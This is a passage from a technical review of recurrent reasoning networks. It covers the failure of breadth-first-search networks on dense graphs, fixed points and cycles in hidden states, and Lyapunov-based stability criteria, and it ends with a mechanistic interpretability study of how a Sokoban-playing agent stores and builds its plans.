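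The study's main network also receives each node's degree, the number of its neighbors, which breadth-first search doesn't need. The researchers trained 23 copies with different random seeds, and all 23 were correct on mazes that take 403 search steps. Six of them failed on chains of 64 densely linked groups of 16 nodes, although these graphs take only about 77 steps on average. All six had reproduced every step correctly on all 6,000 training graphs. On the chains, they were correct for a number of steps, then suddenly marked nodes as reached before the search could have reached them, which the study calls a premature flood.

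The degree input triggered this failure. The same six networks made no errors on chains with groups of four or eight nodes, but with groups of 16, every node has a degree at or above the highest in the training graphs. Fixing the degree input at a typical value made all the networks exact on all 21 test sets. Feeding a falsely high degree to every node of a maze also made all six flood on mazes they had previously handled without error.

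The experimenters also tested whether the six networks were counting steps and flooding after a learned number of them, the kind of dependence that progressive loss is meant to prevent. They held the degree input at a typical value for the first part of a run and then switched to the true one. A network that counted steps would get closer to flooding during the typical steps, but one whose hidden state drifts toward the flood only under unusual inputs would not. One network flooded at step 16 under the true input. After 32 typical steps it flooded at step 40, where pure counting predicts step 33 and pure drift predicts step 48. By a criterion fixed in advance, three of the six networks drifted, three fell in between and none counted. In new training runs with progressive loss, 5 of 23 networks still flooded.

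Adding just 200 dense graphs to the training set removed every failure of the main network, without making it worse on the other test graphs. Retraining probably had a different result for the maze networks because they needed a different procedure, since dead-end filling doesn't work on mazes with loops. Breadth-first search works the same way on dense and sparse graphs, so the main network only had to learn to ignore an irrelevant input.

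Networks can still flood without the degree input. The benchmark that supplied the task has its own network designs, which never receive the degree. In two of them, some copies began flooding at nearly the same step, 18 or later, on both dense chains and sparse mazes. Testing only on dense graphs that take four or five steps to search would have missed this failure, and testing only on deep mazes would have missed the one caused by the degree input. Agreement at every step on small graphs did not rule out either failure, so a step-by-step match between a maze network and dead-end filling would also have to be checked on mazes unlike those in training.

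## Measuring whether the hidden state settles

A network that recomputes its answer at every iteration can reach a correct answer and then lose it. Whether it does depends on how its hidden state changes over a long run, which experimenters can measure directly. These measurements are good evidence about whether extra iterations will spoil a correct answer, but weaker evidence about what the network computes.

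### Fixed points, limit cycles and drift

For a given problem x, the recurrent block is an iterated map, a function whose output becomes its next input:

zₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, x)

Here zₜ is the hidden state after t iterations. For a 9 × 9 maze it consists of about 74,000 numbers, but maps of a single number already show the main things that can happen in a long run:

- f(z) = z/2 + 1 has a fixed point at 2, since 2/2 + 1 = 2. From 0 it produces 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, halving the distance to 2 each time.
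- f(z) = 3.2z(1 − z) has a limit cycle. From 0.5 it produces 0.8, 0.512, 0.7995, 0.5129, and from then on it alternates between about 0.799 and 0.513.
- f(z) = 1.1z drifts. From 1 it produces 1.1, 1.21, 1.331, and the numbers grow without limit.

The alternating map also has a fixed point, at 0.6875, but nearby values move away from it, so a run from 0.5 never settles there. A network can likewise have a fixed point that it never reaches.

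Experimenters usually track the change per iteration, ‖zₜ₊₁ − zₜ‖. It falls to zero as the state approaches a fixed point, but in the alternating map it levels off at about 0.286.

### A maze network that alternates between two states

Bansal and colleagues measured how much the hidden state changed from one iteration to the next while their networks solved 13 × 13 mazes. The change shrank in networks with recall and grew very large in networks without it. They concluded that their successful networks converge to a fixed point and therefore need no rule for when to stop.

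But the change per iteration also shrinks while a state approaches a small limit cycle. Knutson and colleagues ran the same group's maze network for much longer and examined the hidden states from iterations 3,001 to 3,400. In some runs, the change had levelled off above zero because the network was alternating between two points, as a projection of the states onto their three directions of greatest variation showed. In other runs, it alternated between two closed loops.

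To count such cases, Knutson and colleagues used topological data analysis, which describes the shape of a set of points. The method places a small ball around each of the 400 hidden states. The Betti number B₀ is the number of separate pieces the balls form, and B₁ is the number of holes enclosed by loops of balls. Both depend on the size of the balls, so the method counts only pieces and holes that persist over a wide range of sizes. A fixed point gives B₀ = 1 and B₁ = 0, a two-point cycle gives B₀ = 2 and B₁ = 0, and a pair of loops gives B₀ = 2 and B₁ = 2.

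The table shows how many of 100 mazes of each size led the network to each kind of behavior.

| Maze size | Fixed point | Two-point cycle | Two loops | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 | 15 | 79 | 0 | 6 |
| 19 × 19 | 0 | 88 | 5 | 7 |
| 29 × 29 | 0 | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| 39 × 39 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 49 × 49 | 0 | 98 | 2 | 0 |
| 59 × 59 | 0 | 98 | 2 | 0 |

This network solved every maze in the size tests when it ran for 3,000 iterations, even though its hidden state did not settle. The equilibrium model of Anil and colleagues reached a fixed point on every large maze but still made errors, so settling is neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct answer.

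Betti numbers ignore the order in which the network visits its states, so a long stay in one place followed by a long stay in another would also count as a two-point cycle. In the example that Knutson and colleagues plot, the constant change per iteration rules this out. They report no correlation between long-run behavior and accuracy. However, the alternating network made no errors on these mazes, so its accuracy did not vary between runs, and the finding rests on comparing two networks that differ in other ways. This is not enough to conclude that settling never matters.

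A common stopping rule ends the run when the change per iteration falls below a threshold, which may never happen if the hidden state cycles between two points. Anil and colleagues had already seen signs of cycles in a related model, so their definition of path independence allows for cycles.

### When a moving state cannot change the answer

The head of the maze network reduces the 128 numbers at each pixel to two scores, one for each label. A huge number of hidden states therefore give the same answer, and training doesn't favor any one of them because it grades only the answer. For example, if the answer in the alternating map is "yes" whenever z is above 0.4, the answer is always "yes" even though the state never settles.

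*Think Shallow, Solve Deep* gives a condition under which a moving state can't change the answer. It uses three quantities:

- δₜ = ‖zₜ₊₁ − zₜ‖ is the change at iteration t.
- Lₜ = δₜ + δₜ₊₁ + … is the length of the whole path that the state has yet to travel.
- μₜ is the margin, the largest distance such that every state closer than that to zₜ gives the same answer as zₜ.

Proposition 1(a) states that if Lₜ < μₜ, the answer never changes again. The proof takes one line. For any later iteration s, the straight-line distance from zₜ to zₛ is at most the length of the path between them:

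‖zₛ − zₜ‖ ≤ δₜ + … + δₛ₋₁ ≤ Lₜ < μₜ

So zₛ lies within the margin and gives the same answer as zₜ.

Proposition 1(b) covers the case where the remaining path is infinitely long, so no number of unchanged answers guarantees that the next answer will be the same. For example, if f(z) = z − 0.1 and the answer is "yes" as long as z is positive, a state that starts at 5.05 gives "yes" for 50 iterations and then changes its answer. Shrinking steps alone don't prevent this. If a state starts at 5 and decreases by 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, it crosses zero at the 83rd step, when the steps are down to about 0.012, because the sum of the steps has no limit.

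The condition in part (a) is sufficient but not necessary. A two-point cycle has an infinitely long path, so part (a) does not apply to it, but its answer can still be safe. The block always maps a given hidden state to the same next state, so if a hidden state recurs exactly, the answers after it recur too.

An experimenter can observe only part of a run, so applying the proposition requires assuming that the changes keep shrinking after the measurements stop. If every change, including those not observed, is at most γ times the one before, with γ below 1, then Lₜ is at most δₜ/(1 − γ). The proposition does not establish that the answer is correct, since a wrong answer can also have a wide margin.

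### Four criteria and what can imitate them

*Think Shallow, Solve Deep* makes problems harder without making them larger. In its Sudoku task, 20 to 70 percent of the cells are empty, but the training grids are at most half empty. In the reachability task, a network must mark which nodes of a 16-node graph it can reach from a given node. The search takes 2 or 3 rounds in training and up to 12 in testing. Exactly 13 nodes are always reachable, so the number of reachable nodes doesn't indicate the difficulty. In the addition task, the network adds two 32-bit numbers, and difficulty is measured by the longest run of carries, which is 2 or 4 positions in training and up to 28 in testing.

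The researchers trained every network on the same 800 examples per training level with 16 iterations, then tested each one with up to 128. They compared their own design, several versions of it with one component removed, and seven existing architectures that they rebuilt at a similar size.

They judge whether a network makes good use of extra iterations by four criteria. Each excludes something that could pass for a learned procedure.

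| Criterion | What has to hold | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | On problems harder than any in training, accuracy rises beyond the training depth | Coverage, which gives a flat depth curve |
| R2 | Harder problems need more iterations before the answer stops changing, and the final answer is right | A state that merely moves for longer on harder inputs |
| R3 | The correct answer rises gradually in the network's ranking of possible answers | A guess at the first iteration that later ones only polish |
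| R4 | Further iterations neither change nor damage the answer | An answer that later iterations destroy, or a guess that happens to stay frozen |

On Sudoku, the study's own design met all four criteria. Its gain from 19 to 34 percent on harder puzzles satisfied R1. The answer took longer to stop changing as difficulty increased, from an average of 2.8 iterations to 19.6. The correct digits moved steadily up the ranking, and the hidden state settled.

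R1 is too strict for some tasks. Reachability problems need at most 12 rounds of search, so 16 iterations are enough for all of them, and we shouldn't expect accuracy to rise after that. The main design got 92 percent of the graphs right at the first unseen depth, and its accuracy stayed at that level through 128 iterations. This result is consistent with a learned search, but also with coverage.

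A rebuilt version of the Tiny Recursive Model, a small puzzle solver, gave the closest match between iterations and steps. On additions with a run of 16 carries, its answer stopped changing after 14.5 to 15.1 iterations. We would expect this if the model moved the carry about one position per iteration. But the match is only behavioral evidence and doesn't establish that the network learned that procedure.

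### Settling, marginal and drifting networks

The researchers estimated a Lyapunov exponent for each network so that they could classify the networks without using their scores. Each iteration multiplies the gap between two nearly identical hidden states by some factor, and the exponent is the average natural logarithm of that factor in the direction where the gap grows fastest. For f(z) = z/2 + 1, the gap halves each time, so the exponent is about −0.69. For f(z) = z − 0.1, the gap stays the same and the exponent is 0. For f(z) = 1.1z, the gap grows by 10% each time and the exponent is about 0.095.

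A network counts as settling if its exponent is below −0.05, which means that gaps shrink by about 5 percent or more per iteration. It counts as drifting above 0.05 and as marginal in between. The study describes four ways in which networks failed:

- **Identity.** The block without recall, which returns its hidden state unchanged, is at a fixed point immediately but has computed nothing.
- **Marginal.** The hidden state keeps wandering without settling or growing. Such networks fitted the easy problems, and then extra iterations had no effect or did damage. Marginal versions of the Universal Transformer fell from 0.95 after 32 iterations to 0.05 after 128 on the addition task.
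- **Drift.** The main design drifted when the researchers removed its fixed-point objective, a training penalty on how far the hidden state moves in the final iteration. Its path through the space of hidden states became ten times as long.
- **Settled but wrong.** Sudoku networks that could not pass information along rows, columns and boxes settled faster than any others and solved nothing.

The identity failure and the wrong fixed points both show that a useful fixed point must depend on the problem in the right way. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* examines this dependence mathematically. Without recall, the map is the same for every problem, so all problems share one set of fixed points, and a problem can affect only which of them the run reaches. The paper proves that this set is countable and that networks without recall cannot have fixed points that depend strongly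 on the input. Combining recall with normalization outside the block reliably allows fixed points that attract nearby states and vary smoothly with the problem, while training remains stable. In small transformers trained on chess, Sudoku and running sums, performance followed these predictions.

### Removing and adding the fixed-point objective

Networks that settle and networks that drift also differ in other parts of their design, so *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* tests whether settling helps by changing only the fixed-point objective. In the table, "best accuracy" is a network's highest score within 128 iterations on the first level beyond training. "Largest loss" is the biggest drop, on any level, from a network's best score to its score at 128 iterations. The generic design is a plain recurrent network without the main design's special components.

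| Task and design | Best accuracy without the objective | Largest loss without it | Best accuracy with the objective | Largest loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, main design | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Reachability, main design | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Addition, generic design | 0.12 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0 |

The benefit of the objective depended on the task. On Sudoku, it was necessary for solving harder puzzles. On reachability, the drifting networks had higher peak accuracy, and the objective only kept extra iterations from ruining the answers. On addition, the objective was necessary for solving harder problems and also kept extra iterations from ruining the answers.

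The results depended on the strength of the penalty. On addition, a weight of 0.005 was enough to make the generic network settle and keep its answers, but its accuracy on harder problems was still low. At a weight of 0.02, that accuracy rose to between 0.60 and 0.97. On Sudoku, a weight of 1 made the main design settle very quickly, and it solved all its training puzzles but none of the harder ones. Bear and colleagues faced the same tradeoff when they chose their Lipschitz constant.

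Another experiment tested whether a stable answer is enough by penalizing changes in the decoded answer and leaving the hidden state free. On Sudoku, these networks solved no harder puzzles. On reachability, they peaked at 0.91 to 0.95, but on the worst level extra iterations made nearly every correct answer wrong. Training a network to keep its answer for one more iteration evidently does not make it keep that answer for a hundred.

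The addition result is weak evidence of a longer computation, because a network could solve the first unseen level within its training depth. That level has runs of 8 carries, and training used 16 iterations, enough to move a carry one position at a time. The researchers retrained the main design with only 8 iterations to test whether it could handle runs longer than its training depth. One of an initial five networks got 88 percent right on runs of 16 carries, but of 25 networks, only one exceeded 50 percent on runs of 16, and none did on runs of 28. The settling networks did keep the answers they had. So on addition, the objective makes extra iterations safe, but there is no good evidence that it lets a network perform more steps than it could in training.

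### How far the statistics go

In the study's original experiments, 164 trained networks did well enough on familiar problems for a drop in accuracy to be meaningful. Seventeen of them settled, and none of these lost more than 0.004 in accuracy when run for extra iterations. Accuracy fell by more than 0.1 in 30 percent of the 129 marginal networks and 22 percent of the 18 drifting ones.

Copies of one design trained on one task tend to behave alike, so the 164 networks are not independent trials. When the researchers resampled whole groups of such copies, the difference in safety remained, with unsafe networks 14 percentage points more common among those that didn't settle (interval 6 to 24). The difference in accuracy gains was no longer statistically significant. The claim that settling networks gain more from extra iterations therefore depends on individual depth curves and on the experiments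 with the fixed-point objective.

The researchers also looked for a measurement of the hidden state that would identify networks able to solve harder problems. Their best candidate was the spread between the largest and smallest of eight Lyapunov exponents, each for a different direction of movement. In successful networks, the state settled much faster in some directions than in others. In a random pair of networks where only one extrapolates, that network has the larger spread about 85 percent of the time (a score of 0.846). Training accuracy does as well (0.851). The spread was more useful among networks that settled, where it scored 0.872 at separating those that had learned something from those that hadn't.

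The experiments show that the fixed-point objective caused the changes in behavior, but the researchers say it may not have worked only by making the state settle. When they added the objective to the Universal Transformer on addition, the exponent turned negative and the largest loss fell from 0.59 to 0.17, but the model's best accuracy on harder problems also fell, from 0.72 to 0.54.

### Fitting the two studies together

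Knutson and colleagues conclude that the manner of convergence doesn't seem to matter, while *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* finds that settling makes extra iterations safe. These results are compatible because settling was sufficient but not necessary for safety in the second study. Seventy percent of the marginal networks lost no more than 0.1. A maze network that alternates between two states without losing its answer would be another example of safety without settling.

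The two studies also use "settling" in different senses. A negative Lyapunov exponent shows that nearby states move closer together, which can happen even as they approach a cycle. The alternating map's exponent is about −0.92, well within the range that counts as settling. Nobody seems to have published the exponent for the maze network, which may well be negative too. The newer study looked for cycles in its own networks and found none.

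In another experiment in *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, the generic network learned to add numbers of various lengths. It settled on its answer within about five iterations, while its hidden state kept moving in directions that don't affect the output. A network of the same design trained on running sums had almost identical hidden-state measurements, but its accuracy on training-length strings fell from 1.00 to 0.65 with extra iterations. No measurement of the hidden state alone distinguished the two networks, so an experimenter has to check the answers as well.

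### Convergence as a guide to the right answer

If hidden states that settle tend to give correct answers, a network could use convergence to choose between answers. In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) propose that reasoning networks succeed when they learn attractors that correspond to solutions. An attractor is a fixed point or a small set of states, such as a limit cycle, toward which nearby states move. During training, Huang et al. start each run from a random hidden state and add a little noise at every iteration, which should make the correct attractors easier to reach.

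Training used at most 16 iterations. On a set of very hard Sudokus, the network solved 86.4 percent with 16 iterations at test time and 93.0 percent with 64. It reached 99.8 percent when the researchers ran it from 128 random starts and kept the answer from the run that had settled most. On a maze task, the same changes raised accuracy from 82.2 to 88.9 and then to 93.0 percent. Only the gain from 16 to 64 iterations comes from a longer computation. The gain from 128 starts comes from making more attempts and selecting one, and a network could improve this way without a reliable procedure for solving the puzzle.

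Choosing the run that settles most works only after suitable training. In a network trained without random starts and noise, this was sometimes worse than taking a majority vote, because the network also had attractors for wrong answers. Huang and colleagues therefore describe convergence "not as a task-agnostic certificate, but as a learned proxy".

They also repeat the comparison between recurrent and feed-forward networks on these Sudokus. A feed-forward network with 42 distinct blocks fitted 93.8 percent of its training puzzles and solved 2.6 percent of new ones. A network that repeats two blocks 21 times, which has the same depth and a twentieth of the weights, fitted 94.5 percent and solved 32.6 percent. Repetition made this large difference without extra iterations at test time, so the result can't be evidence that the network runs a procedure for longer. But it makes memorization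 a less likely explanation for the performance of the repeated blocks.

### Stopping when the state settles

Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, use convergence to decide when a run ends. Their looped transformer stops once the change per iteration is small compared with the hidden state itself. A cycle would defeat this rule, and they found that on some inputs the state did circle around a fixed point without reaching it. Their remedy is damping, which moves the state only part of the way at each iteration:

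g(z) = ηf(z) + (1 − η)z

Here η is between 0 and 1, and g has exactly the same fixed points as f. With η = 1/2, the damped version of the alternating map goes from 0.5 to 0.65, 0.689 and 0.687, and converges to the fixed point at 0.6875, which the undamped map never reached. When the state consists of many numbers, a small enough η makes the iteration converge near a fixed point if every eigenvalue of the block's matrix of derivatives there has a real part below 1. The eigenvalues are the factors by which small deviations grow or shrink in particular directions, and the alternating map has only one, −1.2. The network starts with a larger η and reduces it when the change per iteration stops shrinking.

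On the same kind of very hard Sudoku, Movahedi and colleagues report 94.2 percent from single runs, with more iterations on puzzles that have more empty cells. They also trained the network on sequences of length 32 to compute running products of permutations of five objects. On sequences of length 128, it was 98 to 99 percent correct, and the number of iterations before it stopped grew smoothly with length. R2 requires this combination of longer computation on longer sequences and correct results. Movahedi and colleagues note that their network didn't learn a much faster solution that exists for one version of the task, in which the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the length.

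The stopping rule is looser than Proposition 1. It compares the latest change with a threshold, 0.1 in these tests, whereas the proposition concerns the whole remaining path. If changes shrink by only 1 percent per iteration, a change of 0.1 can still leave a path of length about 10. The network stopped close to the point where its accuracy levelled off, so the rule worked on these problems, but it does not guarantee that the answer would have stayed the same if the network had kept running.

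Neither design settles under all training conditions. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* rebuilt both and trained them on 800 Sudokus per level. Each solved about 1 percent of the harder puzzles, and extra iterations didn't help. The rebuilt equilibrium reasoner included a penalty on movement that training never reduced. Without the penalty, the same network improved from 14 percent at the training depth to 34 percent with more iterations. The pseudocode published by Huang and colleagues contains no such penalty, so the low score may be due to the rebuilt version and not to their method.

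## A Sokoban-playing network whose plans were read from its activations

For most of the networks discussed so far, researchers have inferred the computation from the networks' answers, their responses to disturbances, and overall measurements of the hidden state. For one network, which plays the puzzle game Sokoban, they have also traced much of the computation in the weights. Like deep thinking networks, it does better with extra iterations, so researchers can check whether this gain was a good guide to the mechanism.

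### Sokoban and the agent

Sokoban is played on a grid of walls and floor squares, with boxes and an equal number of targets. The player must push every box onto a target and can never pull one. To push a box, the player has to stand on the side opposite the direction of the push. A box in a corner is therefore permanently stuck, and the level is lost if the corner isn't a target. Pushing a box into a corridor can also make a level unsolvable by cutting the player off from another box. The consequences of a bad push may only appear many moves later.

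Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained agents on 10 × 10 levels with four boxes. Their design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has a recurrent block made of D convolutional LSTM layers, gated layers like those in NeuralSolver. Before each move, the agent applies the block N times:

sₜ = f(f(… f(sₜ₋₁, iₜ) …, iₜ), iₜ)

Here iₜ is the encoded board at move t and s is the hidden state. The block receives the board at every iteration, as in networks with recall. Unlike in a deep thinking network, the hidden state carries over from one move to the next, so the agent can continue a computation while it moves. Most later work uses DRC(3,3), which has three layers and three iterations per move.

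The agent was trained by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they led to higher reward. It earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target. It lost 1 point for each box it took off a target and a small amount for every step. The training was model-free, meaning the agent had no simulator of the game and no built-in search procedure.

After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99 percent of new levels, compared with 84 percent for an agent with a built-in component for simulating moves. On levels with seven boxes, DRC(3,3) lost 3.5 percent in performance, while DRC(1,1), which has one layer and runs one iteration per move, lost 18.5 percent.

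### Extra steps before the first move

Guez and colleagues gave the network more iterations on an unchanged board by making the agent do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of a level. This raised the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5 percent in DRC networks, but not in a simpler LSTM without convolutions. They concluded that DRC networks had learned a scalable strategy that repeats the same step.

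The choice of levels may have favored this result. The medium set contains only levels that a small DRC failed to solve in ten attempts while the experimenters reset its hidden state before every move. This filter selects levels that are hard for a network that can't carry computation from one move to the next, and extra steps are more likely to help on those levels. On ordinary levels, DRC(3,3) has almost no room to improve.

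In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained another network of the same design, a DRC(3,3) with 1.29 million weights. It solved 76.6 percent of medium levels. Adding six thinking steps, in which the network receives the same board repeatedly and its actions have no effect, increased the success rate by 4.7 percent. The success rate fell slightly beyond 16 thinking steps.

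This is a small gain compared with the maze networks, which went from solving no large mazes to solving nearly all of them. But the Sokoban agent already gets three iterations per move for up to 120 moves. Thinking steps mainly let it do more of that computation before an irreversible push. On levels it solved only with six thinking steps, the agent without them put its first box on a target about four steps too early. In one such level, the agent without thinking steps pushed a box aside and then, while moving a second box toward its target, blocked the way for a third. With thinking steps, it placed the second box first and left room for the others.

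Levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer optimal solutions, as we would expect if the network were working through a longer computation. However, the number of thinking steps did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined. More steps could also make performance worse. The agent solved one level with up to 16 thinking steps but failed it with 32 or more.

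The nine layers applied before each move are enough for information to cross the 8 × 8 playing area, so the gain can't come from information reaching more of the board. But a network that only became more cautious about early pushes might show a similar gain without working out a plan.

### Moving in circles

The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues proposed that training reinforces this because the detour gives the network more iterations before it pushes a box. They recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, and most of the cycles began in the first five steps.

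If the agent moves in cycles to gain time to compute, giving it that time without requiring it to move should make the cycles unnecessary. Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75 percent of the early cycles. In another test, when the agent was about to start a cycle of N steps, the experimenters gave it N thinking steps instead. In at least 60 percent of levels, it then followed the path it had originally taken after the cycle for at least 30 steps, so the cycle had evidently contributed little beyond time to compute.

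They also retrained the network with an action that does nothing and is penalized less than a move. As this penalty was reduced, the agent used the action more often, while the total number of steps in cycles, including these pauses, stayed roughly constant. We would expect this if most circling was a way to wait.

Some cycles are probably accidental, though, and the network doesn't seem to represent whether it is in one. A classifier trained to detect cycles from the hidden state did only slightly better than one that always predicted a cycle. So "buying time" describes what training rewarded and doesn't imply that the network represents a need for more time.

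### Reading a plan from the hidden state

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used linear probes to look for plans inside a DRC(3,3) agent. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers. For each square of the board, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to each. Each prediction used only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square.

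These probes did far better than probes given only the raw board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The raw board is a fairly weak baseline, because a single square of it contains no information about the rest of the level. Beating it doesn't rule out that the network gathers useful information about the surroundings and the probe works out the direction from that.

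How the arrows change is more informative. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps and read its plan after each of the 15 extra iterations. The plans became steadily better at predicting what the agent later did. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) also found that plans grew longer and more accurate during thinking steps, and their probe for box moves predicted at least 90 percent of them 50 steps in advance. But these scores measure agreement with later behavior, so a network that settled firmly on a bad plan would also score well.

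In individual levels, routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at a time. The network also revised its routes. In one example, it first planned to push a box down a corridor, which would have cut the agent off from another box and target. It replaced this plan with a longer route over the next few iterations. The network also formed routes in levels that contained no agent, though it sometimes lost them later. These are selected examples in handcrafted levels, so they show that such revisions occur but not how often. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) separates such evidence into eight claims, four about what probes can recover and four about how plans develop.

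### Changing the plan

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether the plans affect behavior, Bush and colleagues edited them. For each class k, such as "left" or "never", a probe has a list of 32 weights, wₖ. Adding these to the numbers g stored at a square pushes the network toward representing that class there:

g′ = g + wₖ

They built levels with a short and a long route to the same goal, where the agent would normally take the short one. They wrote "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates in percent, with edits from randomly initialized probes for comparison.

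| Layer edited | Agent takes long route | Same, random edit | Box takes long route | Same, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The edits specified only the beginning of the long route, and the network produced the rest. This is better evidence of planning than if an edit had changed only a single move. But random edits also worked fairly often, so part of the effect may come from disrupting the short route.

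Taufeeque and colleagues tested edits on hard levels not designed for testing them. Editing the planned direction of a box changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3 percent of cases. The rate was 82.5 percent when they tried every alternative direction and counted a success if any worked without leading to an obvious dead end. For edits to the agent's own planned direction, the rates were 7.1 and 20.7 percent. The network seems to plan mainly where boxes should go and fit the agent's movements to that plan.

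When the researchers stopped applying an edit that had imposed a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. Maze networks with recall recovered similarly after being given the hidden state from another maze.

### Plans and extra steps during training

If the agent uses these plans, the benefit from extra thinking steps should appear at about the same point in training as the plans. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million training steps for the first 50 million. For each copy, they measured how well probes could read the plans and how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels it solved with five thinking steps than without them. The two measures were strongly correlated, and the benefit became reliable only once probes could read the plans well.

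This agrees with the planning account, but many things improve together early in training, so the edits are better evidence of cause.

After longer training, the gain from extra thinking steps was no longer a simple guide to the network's planning. Taufeeque and colleagues found that most of this gain emerged in the first 70 million training steps. It then slowly shrank on medium levels, even as the agent solved more of them. They speculate that the network had become better at taking extra time on its own when needed.

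A network can also form a plan without repeated layers. The same study trained a ResNet, a feed-forward network that recomputes everything at each move, and a probe could read its planned box moves about as well as those of DRC(3,3). The ResNet built its plan across successive layers within a single pass, and more steps in the game didn't improve the plan. Testing only for gains from extra iterations would therefore have missed it.

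*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) also compares Sokoban agents with and without a hidden state that carries over between moves. With a small computation budget per move, the best recurrent agent had four layers and earned more reward than the best non-recurrent agent, which had eight. This fits the idea that work done on earlier moves can replace layers.

### How the network stores and builds a plan

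In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the network's plans without probes. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel stores one number for every square of the board. In many channels, which the paper calls path channels, a high number at a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. The table shows how the paper classifies all 96 channels.

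| Group | What it represents | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Planned direction of a box | 20 |
| Agent movement | Planned direction of the agent | 10 |
| Combined path | Two or more planned directions | 29 |
| Next action | The immediate next move | 8 |
| Entity | Locations of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | No recognizable pattern | 21 |

Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover moves further ahead, which allows plans to overlap in space. If one box will move right across a square and another will later move down across it, a long-term channel holds the second move until the first is over. The second move then passes to a short-term channel.

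The network builds a plan with convolutional kernels, the small grids of weights that determine how each square affects its neighbors:

1. **Starting.** Kernels in the encoder detect boxes, targets and the agent, and activate path channels on a few squares around them.
2. **Extending.** Plan extension kernels carry this activation along the channel's direction, one square at a time. Some extend routes forward from boxes, others backward from targets. Weaker kernels pass activation to a channel for another direction, which adds a turn. Routes therefore tend to go straight until something blocks them.
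3. **Stopping.** Walls, targets and other boundaries contribute negative values, which keep the route from continuing through them.
4. **Pruning.** The same extension kernels can carry negative values back along a route that has run into an obstacle. This erases its last few steps, and an alternative can take over.
5. **Choosing.** When routes compete at a square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other, and the strongest one wins.
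6. **Acting.** The next-action channels pick out the planned move at the agent's square and pass it to the network's output.

In a level where a box could reach a target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down, both routes were visible almost immediately, with nearly equal activation at the box. Over the next two steps, the slightly stronger one took over. When the researchers removed the connections between the channels for "down" and "right", both routes stayed active, which shows that the network uses those connections to select one route.

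The extension kernels also encode which square a move leads to, so they contain part of a model of the game, even though the network was not given one during training.

### How much of the network the account covers

Taufeeque and colleagues describe their work as a partial reverse-engineering. To test it, they erased the stored values of chosen channels and let the network recompute them, which removes information kept from earlier moves. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6 percent, while erasing the 37 others reduced it by 10.5 percent. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 percent, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference. The plan is stored mostly in the path channels, as they proposed, but the other channels, including the 21 without a label, also matter somewhat.

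Direct edits to the channels worked better than edits based on probes. By the more lenient measure, edits to box-movement channels changed the agent's action in 86.3 percent of cases, against 82.5 percent for the box probe. For agent movement, the figures were 53.2 percent for the channels and 20.7 percent for the probe. The paper attributes this to the probes also giving weight to channels that only happened to correlate with the plan. So the objection to probes was partly right, since they mixed information that drives behavior with information that doesn't.

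The researchers analyzed one trained network in detail and found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four others. Many of the kernels only roughly match the idealized patterns, and the published diagrams average over several of them. A stricter test would be to write a program from the six steps above and compare its moves with the network's on thousands of levels. Knutson and colleagues measured this kind of agreement for dead-end filling but had little direct evidence about the steps inside their maze network, whereas the evidence for the Sokoban agent is strongest on the mechanism.

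### What the extra steps had suggested

The original inference from thinking steps was broadly right. The network does refine a plan by repeating the same step, and extra steps let it finish more of the plan before a push it can't undo. But the behavioral results would have been much the same if the network had extended routes only forward from boxes, or stored them elsewhere. They also didn't show that negative values could travel back along a route and erase it.

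The network's behavior was also a poor guide to where its method would fail. To test larger boards, Taufeeque and colleagues had to replace the network's output layers, which accept only one board size, with a simpler readout. The modified agent solved 64 of 484 levels larger than 10 × 10 in both dimensions. On a series of long zigzag levels, it solved every size up to 15 × 15 and none from 16 × 16 upward, however many thinking steps it received. This result alone might suggest that the network had learned a method limited to small boards.

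Knowing the mechanism suggested a different reason for the limitation, and a way to fix it. In the 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the plan extension kernels by 1.4, which helped longer routes remain active, and the agent solved a 40 × 40 level. One success is little evidence about large levels in general, but it suggests that the rule for extending routes can work at that size, and that part of the limitation was the trained strength of the kernels, which more iterations could not have corrected.

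### Search or some other kind of iteration

Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several possible plans, which may be incomplete, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. An algorithm can benefit from extra iterations without searching in this sense. For example, the usual method for calculating square roots by hand repeatedly improves a single estimate without comparing alternatives.

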